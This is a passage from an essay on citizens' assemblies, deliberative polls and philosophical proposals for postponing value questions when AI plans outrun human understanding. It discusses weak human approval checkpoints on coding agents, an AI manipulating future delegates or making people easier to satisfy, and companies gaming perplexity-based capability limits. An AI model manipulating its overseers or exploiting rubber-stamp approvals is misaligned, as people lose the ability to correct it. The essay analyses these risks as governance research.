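Article 40.3.3 of the Irish constitution, known as the Eighth Amendment, gave the unborn the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out nearly all abortions. Politicians had avoided the subject for years. In 2016 the government referred it to a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. They met from October 2016 to April 2017 and heard from medical, legal and ethical experts and from campaigners on both sides, according to Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2017).

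The assembly voted by 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment in full. The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017) reported that 64% then backed abortion on request. A parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendations and agreed that the constitutional article should be removed. The committee wanted a simple repeal, but the final referendum bill followed the assembly's advice to repeal and replace the article, according to Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change, and Irish law now allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

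The assembly deserves only limited credit for this, because after six months of study its members stood about where the public already did on the basic question. According to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*, only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was, in a poll taken a month before the vote. In the assembly the figure was 13%. The members may have contributed more on the details, such as what should replace the amendment, and by showing politicians that ordinary people could discuss the subject.

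Some evidence suggests that the members understood the issue well. In *Measuring epistemic deliberation on polarized issues*, Suiter, Farrell and colleagues compared the "cognitive complexity" of speakers in the assembly and the parliamentary committee, which is roughly how far they recognise several sides of a question and connect them. Assembly members showed a more complex grasp of abortion, while experts and politicians in the committee adjusted what they said to the political conflict. People who can explain the opposing case are probably not just approving what the experts presented, though this finding doesn't show that the assembly reached the right answer.

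### Two French conventions

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020, had a more technical task. The government asked 150 randomly chosen people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Scientists, economists and interest groups spoke to them, and lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text. They produced 149 proposals.

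President Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. He immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit, and the 2021 climate law weakened many others. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it 3.3 out of 10 on average.

A second convention considered the end of life. Its 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023, and about 76% supported some form of assisted dying under certain conditions. The members could set out the minority's reasons in their report. The National Assembly passed a bill on assisted dying in May 2025.

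The climate convention was asked how to meet a target that the government had already chosen. Its members could judge whether a speed limit was fair to people in the countryside, but had to rely on experts to estimate how much carbon it would save. The convention on dying was asked something much closer to a pure value question. Many of its members had watched a relative die and could say what mattered to them. Neither group had to imagine a kind of life that nobody had lived.

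### A jury on editing embryos

A British citizens' jury in 2022 came somewhat closer to that. Over four days, 21 people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions considered whether the government should ever think about changing the law to allow doctors to edit human embryos to prevent serious genetic disease. Seventeen said yes and four said no.

Nobody could tell the jurors how edited embryos would fare over a lifetime, or what an edit might do to later generations. But the jurors knew what the diseases were like, in most cases better than the scientists did. They could weigh a harm they understood against a risk they could at least describe. Recruiting only people with this experience has a drawback, because someone with no such condition in the family might have worried more about the risk than about the disease. The organisers were charities and researchers, so the government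 had no duty to act on the verdict.

### What a control group adds

Someone who changes their mind during an assembly might have changed it anyway. The best-known test that controls for this is *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin and colleagues report that 523 registered voters completed the weekend, while a control group of 844 answered the surveys at home. The participants in Dallas discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of them.

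Views in the control group barely changed, but some of the participants' views moved a long way:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
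| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together than they did in the control group. People who started at 0 or 10 on the survey's scale moved towards the middle on all 26. They could only move in that direction, but they also moved further than people with equally extreme views in the control group.

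By the following July, participants' opinions on the proposals had drifted most of the way back to where they started, although some effects on how they intended to vote were still visible more than a year later. The organisers reply that a deliberative poll is supposed to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable for advice on the minimum wage, which a later government can change. Short-lived opinions are more worrying for a decision like the long-life programme, because people would have to live for two centuries with a decision based on a view they might have held for one weekend.

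It is also unclear how much the movement had to do with learning. Fishkin and colleagues say that people who received only the information in other deliberative polls hardly changed their opinions. Westwood recorded who said what to whom at another national event (*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, 2015). Well-justified arguments between participants consistently predicted changes of opinion, and gains in knowledge did not explain the changes.

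Lay people can learn things from each other that help them rule on a value question, such as when a Republican hears another participant describe an undocumented relative, even if a knowledge test wouldn't detect what they learned. But persuasion between lay people works less well for the factual side of a plan, where someone can give a well-argued reason that is false.

### Panels on AI

Panels on AI have mostly dealt with its everyday uses. In late 2024, an Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in health care and called for strong regulation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing, and both samples had control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation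 on AI Policies*).

The following month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents, run in partnership with companies including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the same findings. It says such consultation helps companies understand what people expect, but it doesn't commit Meta to following the results.

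When a panel considered how to make AI safe, one of its main ideas was a checkpoint where a person approves what the AI does. But people using Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly everything it asks to do, and in the company's test they approved most of the dangerous commands too. The panel's participants could easily judge whether they would like to have the final say, but they would have needed different evidence to learn how rarely people use it to refuse.

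A Swiss assembly held in November 2025 shows how hard it is to keep the organisers' influence out. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 random addresses. A survey was completed by 734 people, and 177 of them were willing to give up four days. A weighted draw, with replacements for anyone who dropped out, produced a group of 40. The volunteers had more education than the survey's respondents overall, but the draw corrected for this.

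The main expert on both learning days was a professor at the centre, who also helped organise the assembly. Two members of parliament and a speaker from another organisation also took part. By the end, the citizens had a significantly more favourable view of AI. In one of their 20 proposals, they asked for lasting public funding for AI research and gave the university as one of the examples.

None of this shows that anyone steered the citizens. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they wanted limits on AI systems that make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". An experiment on AI in decision processes, summarised in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, did have a control group, and it also found that people supported AI more after learning about specific uses. Perhaps learning about AI simply makes people more supportive of it. But the high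 neutrality rating is weak evidence that nobody steered the citizens, because people new to a subject can notice a rude moderator much more easily than a missing argument.

Interest in such panels is growing. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026. In September, the political theorist Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argued for a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most powerful systems should advance. That question suits a panel better than many that a future AI might ask, because human experts disagree about it publicly and people can understand much of what is at stake.

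### When a machine writes the group's statement

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and AI could take over some of the work. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system in *Science*. They called it the *Habermas Machine*, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. One language model drafts group statements, and a second predicts how much each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

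*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided afterwards, and that members approved more of the statements revised in response to their criticism. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight.

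The machine solves a different problem from the comprehension gap. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, it doesn't inform anyone and is meant for people who are already informed. It also selects statements by predicted approval, which is subject to Goodhart's law. A divided group can approve a statement because it expresses a view they share, or because it is vague enough for everyone to read their own view into it. For example, "People should be free to love in new ways" might get high approval from a group discussing the long-life programme. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a similar philosophical objection from a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to aim at consensus.

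*Habermolt* (2026) notes another limit, that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save a lot of time, but a representative has to predict what its person would say, and its predictions are least reliable on questions the person has never thought about.

AI models can also take the place of the other participants in a deliberation. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans discussed topics from earlier deliberative polls with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted about travel. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. This result is reassuring for subjects like tax, where the models were trained on the same arguments that people make to each other,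 but it gives little evidence about subjects that nobody has argued about yet.

### How good are the objections?

Critics of minipublics complain, often correctly, that organisers and experts frame the choice. The French government fixed the climate target, and the Swiss centre supplied its own expert. The best remedy is the Danish practice of having the panel write the questions and help choose the experts. The Open University calls this agenda-setting by lay members "critical" in its teaching material. Another good safeguard is an advisory committee drawn from opposing sides, as in a deliberative poll. Both work because someone involved knows enough to object when a briefing paper leaves something out.

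Critics also say that people don't learn much. The largest body of evidence, which is about voters who read a panel's findings, partly supports the critics. In Oregon, panels of voters spend four or five days studying a ballot proposal, then write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 such panels in five states, with 10,872 respondents. Earlier analysis of the same data found that reading the statements modestly improved voters' knowledge. Ársælsson and Gastil found that the gains were similar across most groups, though slightly smaller for ethnic minorities and some income groups.

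A modest gain in knowledge may be enough if people lack only a few facts and the question is otherwise familiar. An Oregon voter needs perhaps three or four facts to judge a new tax. We shouldn't expect one page of information, or even four days of deliberation, to prepare people to judge a forecast with a million steps.

The complaint that governments ignore the results has the most support. France's climate convention is one example. Denmark is another, because its government dissolved the Board of Technology in 2011 and left consensus conferences to a private foundation. Ireland is the usual counterexample. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*, credit its minipublics with a significant role in the referendums on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018. But *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* questions whether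 Ireland offers a model that other countries can copy. For an AI system that really deferred to a panel, this problem would disappear, and mistakes by the panel would matter much more. (Whether a panel's verdict could bind everyone else is a separate question.)

### What if no expert understands the plan?

The panels that worked best had experts who disagreed in public, questions that were already about things people care about, and plenty of time. A panel on the long-life programme would have some of these advantages much more fully than others.

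A panel judging stakes that no human expert understands would lose most of the benefit of hearing experts disagree. Lay people usually judge a technical dispute by watching what each expert concedes to a well-informed opponent and asking who stands to gain, rather than by working through it themselves. AI systems could argue in the experts' place, but the panel would then face the same difficulties as any judge in an AI debate. The organisers would also struggle to check the briefing paper, because an advisory committee can catch only the errors and omissions its members can recognise. If the paper described a new form of attachment misleadingly, for example, committee members who sincerely disagreed about everything else might all approve it.

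Human experts would still be useful on parts of the plan. Doctors could argue about the trial data, and economists about inheritance and pensions. The danger is that the panel would focus on these parts because it could discuss them, and would treat the rest as a minor detail.

Whether the question could be put in human terms would depend on the part of the programme. In Ireland and France, doctors and patients had described abortion and dying in such terms for decades before any assembly met. The embryo jurors could describe their question that way themselves. A panel could get the same kind of help with the programme's death rate or its effect on prisons. But no patient or relative could speak from experience about the change in attachment, so the panel would have only the system's own phrases.

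Time would be the easiest condition to preserve, since a government could easily give a panel a year. Members could learn a lot of biology, follow up on answers that didn't satisfy them, and split up the reading of a long forecast. But the 27 days of the French convention on dying were valuable because there was always another doctor, nurse or bereaved family to learn from. Extra days help much less once a panel has heard everything anyone can explain.

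Panels also benefit from having members who think of different things. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of thinking of some important concern, such as what happens to people who want to stop the treatment. One person would miss it 60% of the time, but 14 people thinking independently would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. Real panel members think alike to some extent, so the true figure would be higher, but a mixed group should still be much better than one person at noticing what a summary has left out. This only works for concerns that at least some people can think of. If nobody has a concept for the change in attachment, a panel of any size will miss it.

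## Can a value question wait until people understand it?

A panel that has heard everything anyone can explain about a plan can still postpone its ruling. People who can't judge the plan may be good at judging who should decide about it later. For example, a woman with no view on the new attachments in the long-life programme might trust herself to decide after thinking about them for twenty years, provided nobody drugged or bullied her in that time.

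### A chain of delegates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this idea into a procedure in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, though most of their report is about a narrower problem. In their example, an AI guards a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by what a camera would show afterwards. The AI may know that a plan would only fool the camera. Eliciting its latent knowledge means getting an honest answer to a question such as "Is the diamond still there?", which people can understand even when they can't follow the plan.

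Suppose researchers solve that problem. People could then rely on the AI's answers to plain questions about what would happen to them. They still couldn't ask it whether the far future would be good, because that might depend on concepts they lack, such as whatever it takes to tell if an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way around this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a different tomorrow. A person judges only what would happen to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they ate and whether anyone hurt them.
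2. Out of all the possible versions of themselves, the person picks the one they would most trust to decide next. They can pick someone else if they are about to die or think that someone else is wiser.
3. That delegate picks another delegate in the same way, and this continues for a long time.
4. The AI chooses what to do today by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

A person can choose between a future self who had dinner and one who went hungry without having an opinion about the fate of the galaxy. Later delegates will have learned more, and the hope is that some will eventually understand enough to form that opinion.

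Christiano and colleagues think this requires the AI to realise only that future people, whatever they turn out to want, will be unhappy if they have no power to get it. The AI doesn't have to predict in any detail the opinions of someone who might live thousands of years from now. So it keeps people safe, acquires resources and influence on their behalf, and waits for them to work out what to do with these. In practice, the procedure mostly postpones value questions.

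It also rests on large assumptions. Christiano and colleagues assume that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI pursues complex plans, and that people are content for AI systems to do "the basics" by today's moral standards in the meantime.

### Predicting the answer or waiting for it

Coherent extrapolated volition relies much more on prediction. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would want if he knew better, which is box B.

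He proposes that a powerful AI should act on humanity's volitions where they agree. The AI would model people as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

The boxes are an easy case because the Fred who knows where the diamond is barely differs from the real one. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find their own volition incomprehensible. If people would embrace the new attachments only after acquiring concepts they now lack, the distance is at least medium and perhaps long.

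Yudkowsky would give people's very distant future selves strong power to stop things but only weak power to start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could grasp. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. When the AI can't predict what humanity will decide, it should leave the options open and wait.

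Both proposals involve waiting, but Yudkowsky's AI waits only when its predictions are too uncertain or conflict too much, while Christiano and colleagues' AI waits by default. Their delegates are also people who could really exist, and each judges someone very similar to themselves. This at least partly avoids Conitzer's worry that there may be no fact about what the ants would want after such an enormous change, though enough small steps can add up to the same change.

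The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity as a whole wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* describes the plan in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimates that humanity has about a one in six chance of going extinct this century. People would first bring that risk close to zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, and only then act on the answer. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill has suggested that the reflection might take a million years.

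A long reflection doesn't need an AI that can predict anyone's values, because people would do the thinking themselves. But everyone would have to wait until the thinking was done. If one group went ahead and settled other star systems, it could decide the question for everybody. Someone would therefore need enough power to stop every such group for thousands of years, and giving anyone that much power could be as hard to undo as the choices people were trying to postpone.

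### What could go wrong along the chain?

Each delegate might choose slightly badly, and the errors could add up. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk but argue that people already run it, because everyone makes choices that shape who they will be tomorrow and then relies on that future self to do the same.

The size of the drift depends on whether the daily errors cancel out. Over a century, or about 36,500 days, random and independent errors typically add up to only about 191 times one day's error (the square root of 36,500), while errors that all push in the same direction add up to 36,500 times one day's error. A steady push too small to notice is therefore much more dangerous than ordinary carelessness. Daily life has some steady pushes, such as advertising, but it doesn't normally include a system that searches thousands of possible versions of tomorrow for the one a person will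 like best.

Someone might also deliberately lead people to the wrong conclusion. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips and designs a ten-second advert. Five years after watching it, a man decides to devote his life to making paperclips. He can't find anything wrong with how he reached this decision, so asking him won't reveal the manipulation.

They propose comparing him with other versions of himself. Before watching the advert, he had no strong preference about which of many adverts to see, so the versions of him who saw different ones all looked equally trustworthy. Nearly all of them think a life of making paperclips is a bad idea. The AI can conclude that something probably went wrong with the one who disagrees, without knowing how the advert worked. Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess and say it needs much more work,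 partly because the AI would have to answer questions about worlds that never happen.

They also describe a case where it fails. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the sane versions breathing normal air would be a minority, and comparing versions would favour the mad ones. They would therefore let the AI override the average when one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to.

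Rare good ideas create a similar problem. If only one in a thousand versions of a person happened to hear a convincing argument against slavery, the comparison would make that version look manipulated. The AI could check by giving the other 999 the same argument, but this wouldn't distinguish the argument from a good enough advert, which would also convince them.

Another objection is that people's later contentment doesn't show that things went well. An AI that has to satisfy future people could gather resources for them or make them easier to satisfy, and the second might be much less work. Christiano and colleagues reply that the people who judge a possible future should not be the ones living in it, so that manipulating its inhabitants can't improve its score. This works well when an outsider can see what has happened, as with a world full of paperclip makers. But if the future is strange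 enough, an outsider may have little to go on except how happy its inhabitants say they are.

Some decisions can't wait, for example if a rival AI is about to seize control. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes a different chain for this situation, in which people would hand urgent work to AI systems only slightly more capable than necessary, and those systems would build better-aligned successors, which would do the same. Humans would keep control of slower decisions that depend heavily on values, such as how to govern Earth in the long run. The post warns that doing this in a rush would be extremely risky, even if it might be the best option left.

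Urgent decisions may also be hard to separate from value questions. The post mentions that AI systems could gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Many people would want a say in which of those the systems did.

### Questions that people have postponed

Governments have deliberately postponed a few value questions. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had to advise on research using human embryos. Its members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo. They left open the question of when a person begins to exist and recommended that nobody keep an embryo alive for research beyond 14 days, roughly when the first sign of the body's main axis appears. Parliament made this law in 1990, and many other countries adopted the same limit.

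For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change it soon grew. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped listing research beyond 14 days as prohibited, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days.

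The 14-day limit on embryo research held partly because anyone can count the days. Scientists learned a great deal about embryos while it was in force, but people still disagree about the moral status of embryos, so waiting did not settle the value question.

France has done something similar with its most dangerous nuclear waste, some of which will remain hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. A 1991 law gave researchers 15 years to study the options before parliament chose one. In 2006 parliament chose storage deep underground, on condition that it remain reversible for at least a century. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and running the site or to reconsider earlier choices. Officials must review how this is working at least every five years, and only a new law can authorise closing the site permanently.

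To keep the decision reversible, people have to maintain and guard an open site, and reversing the decision gets harder as the site fills up. But the French arrangement has an advantage that many AI plans would lack, because storing the waste doesn't change the values of the people who will later decide whether to dig it up.

### Keeping AI's lead small

Postponement can also apply to AI itself. If developers kept systems from getting too far ahead of people, fewer plans would be beyond human understanding, and people would have less need for ways to bridge the comprehension gap.

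Altman and Brockman proposed limits of this kind in their November 2026 essay for OpenAI. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI but restricting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing a limit. In the essay, Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

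It does suggest a yardstick, *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

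Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw problems with using it to set a limit. Perplexity reflects only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

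A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which creates its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit loosened.

These are serious problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have blocked very little of the company's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that reasoning models anyone can download still improved at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the best of them did overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume,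 a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary text worse than its real ability would suggest. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and that it could be part of a better system.

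Value questions raise a further difficulty, because perplexity measures a property of the model, not what people understand. Constantin reports that the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters. But, as with the EU's oversight rules, people could understand the system without understanding its plan.

A system with a smaller lead would probably produce fewer forecasts that nobody could follow and fewer ideas that nobody had words for. A smaller lead would help less when people haven't formed the relevant values yet. If doctors had invented the long-life treatment without AI, people would be just as unsure whether they wanted to love differently.

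### Postponing the long-life programme

About 60 million people die each year, and the long-life programme could presumably save many of them, so waiting could mean many more deaths. Suppose that starting the full programme now has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that nobody can undo it. Starting now is then worth 2 on average. If a delay were certain to reveal whether the programme was good or bad, people would start it only if it was good, and the average would rise to 6 before subtracting the harm done by waiting. Waiting would be worthwhile if that harm was less than 4. If the delay had only a one in ten chance of revealing the answer, the harm would have to be less than 0.4.

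The case for waiting depends on what people would learn. Doctors could use the time to study failure rates and side effects. But people would probably learn very little about the new attachments by discussing them for thirty years, because nobody would have any. A small group of volunteers would have to go first. Others could live alongside them and perhaps develop words for what had changed, much as people without children learn something about parenthood from their friends. The volunteers would be taking a risk, because they might not be able to undo the change.

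Letting the volunteers judge their own progress one day at a time would be a mistake. Each day they would be asked to trust someone only a day more altered than themselves, which would seem reasonable every time. After a century, the people approving the programme could be ones the original volunteers would never have chosen as delegates, even though nobody had lied to them. Christiano and colleagues' separation of judges from inhabitants suggests a better test. Untreated people could compare each volunteer with interviews recorded before the treatment began, which would reveal slow changes that day-to-day comparisons miss.

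Yudkowsky's rule about distant selves would help too. Under it, a prediction by the system that people would regret the new attachments would be enough reason to hold off, but a prediction that they would eventually be glad of them wouldn't be enough reason to start.

People could also make waiting much less harmful. The forty-year version of the treatment, which doesn't affect memory or attachment, would keep many of them alive while the larger question stayed open. The full programme could remain closed to new participants until people voted to open it. Doing nothing would then preserve the choice, as it does at the French waste site, which must stay open until parliament votes to close it. Even so, after forty years the volunteers would have lived through only a fifth of the two extra centuries, and people would have to guess about the rest or wait again.

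## Does a ruling made without understanding carry authority?

Suppose people eventually decide they have waited long enough and vote on the full long-life programme, and 60% approve it. The campaign was fair, and the system told everyone that the treatment would change how they form attachments. But none of the voters understood what the new attachments would be like.

The vote could have done three different things. It could have made people more likely to choose the better option. It could have made starting the programme *rightful*, so that it wrongs nobody. And it could have made someone *answerable*, meaning that they have to justify the choice and take the blame if it goes badly.

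A ruling can be accurate, legitimate or accountable without being all three. Excellent engineers whom nobody appointed might reach the right answer about the dam, but the council would have no duty to follow it. A jury's verdict is usually legitimate, but jurors don't normally have to explain it, and nobody punishes them for an honest mistake. The Cigna doctors who signed denials without reading them did almost nothing to make the decisions accurate, but every denial had a doctor's name on it.

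Voters who understand this little probably did not improve the choice much, so the vote's value depends mostly on whether it made the programme legitimate or made someone accountable.

Being rightful also has two parts. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch separates a state's *legitimacy*, which makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce commands, from its *authority*, its power to create duties. The vote might make it permissible to treat volunteers without giving opponents a duty to help pay for the treatment.

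### Is a fair vote enough?

On a purely procedural view, the vote is binding because it was fair. Everyone had an equal say, whether or not they understood the biology.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, objects that a coin flip is also fair, and much cheaper than an election, yet almost nobody thinks it could justify a law the way an election can. He concludes that part of democracy's authority comes from its tendency to make good decisions. Democracy has to do better than random, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate method available.

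He compares this to a jury trial. A jailer who believes that a convicted man is innocent still shouldn't free him, at least within limits. The verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, but it wouldn't bind him if juries convicted people at random.

Estlund argues that even if accuracy matters, being the most accurate doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule. He calls the opposite inference the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund requires a justification for its authority that every reasonable point of view could accept. He doesn't count views such as the belief that one race should rule the others as reasonable. Reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, so expertise alone doesn't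 meet this requirement.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in a debate on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy too, since reasonable people can object to any arrangement. In the long-life vote, for example, a reasonable person could refuse to be bound by voters who didn't know what they were approving.

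Estlund's own theory also gives this vote only partial support. Voters may well do better than chance on the treatment's price and death rate, but they could do worse than chance on the attachments. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 10,001 voters each have an independent 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Estlund thinks there are fatal obstacles to applying this theorem to democracy. One problem here is that voters' errors wouldn't be independent, because a phrase like "love more widely" could mislead millions of them in the same way.

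A procedure's good record gives little authority to a ruling made without understanding. If a jury that had judged burglaries well then heard a trial in a language no juror spoke, its verdict would have little authority. The same objection applies to defending voters' rulings on the grounds that authority belongs to the procedure as a whole and that elections generally do better than chance.

None of this gives the system a right to decide instead. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan describes Jason Brennan's argument that ignorance can disqualify people from ruling over others. This does not imply that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. Brennan's principle might disqualify the whole electorate from ruling on the new attachments and still leave the system without authority.

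### Can citizens choose the aims and leave the means to experts?

Perhaps voters need to understand only what they want. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher (not Paul Christiano, the AI researcher), argues that citizens should choose society's aims, while experts work out how to achieve them. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes four safeguards that he relies on to keep the experts faithful:

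- **Solidarity:** citizens can trust experts who share their political and moral aims.
- **Overlapping understanding:** many people understand part of an expert's work, so they can check the expert's reasoning and honesty.
- **Competition:** experts with rival political views look for evidence that the others have ignored.
- **Sanctions:** experts who are incompetent or dishonest lose support and positions.

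The dam could have all four. The council asks for cheap electricity and says that no more than two villages may be lost, and engineers choose the turbines. A local builder understands some of the engineering, and a rival firm has an incentive to find mistakes.

With a very capable AI, competition probably holds up best, since another company's system could look for faults. Overlapping understanding is more likely to fail. It depends on a chain of people, in which a minister's adviser follows some of the economics and an economist follows some of the climate science, and the chain breaks wherever no human can follow any of the AI's reasoning. People can still impose sanctions by switching the system off, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

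A more basic problem is that means can raise value questions of their own. Voters chose a long and healthy life as the aim, and the system found a treatment that achieves it. The change in attachment is a side effect of the treatment, but it affects much of what people wanted a long life for. Christiano could say that this makes it a question about aims, which should go back to the citizens. That seems right, but they are the same people who couldn't answer it before.

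*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) reports his view that someone has power when they know which policies will promote their interests. By that demanding standard, people in the long-life vote had equal votes but not much power.

Prijić-Samaržija largely accepts the division of labour but worries that it requires blind trust. She would require citizens to have evidence that the experts and procedures are reliable, such as their reputations or signs that the four safeguards are working. The experts' authority then comes from the citizens' own judgment that trusting them is reasonable. Voters could have such evidence about the system's medical forecasts, but little about its judgment of the new attachments.

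### Reasons that people can follow

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* argues against proposals that require citizens to obey decisions through *blind deference* to others. (Deference here means accepting someone else's judgment, not a system's deferral to people.) According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, she objects to deference to majorities, experts and randomly selected panels. A panel may have learned a great deal, but everyone else would have to obey a conclusion they had no part in reaching.

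By her standard, a vote of the whole public is better than a verdict from 99 people. But the voters still trusted the system's description of what the new attachments would be like, and the 40% who lost have to live with the result.

Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that full endorsement by everyone is unattainable if it means something close to complete consensus, and that people can reasonably use others' judgment in many ways without deferring blindly. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont replies to Thomas Christiano that she uses blind deference to identify a minimal condition for self-government. Both could accept that someone who can notice a doctor's mistakes and change doctors isn't deferring blindly. Voters would keep some of that control if they approved a trial they could stop, but much less if they approved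 a permanent change to everyone who takes the treatment.

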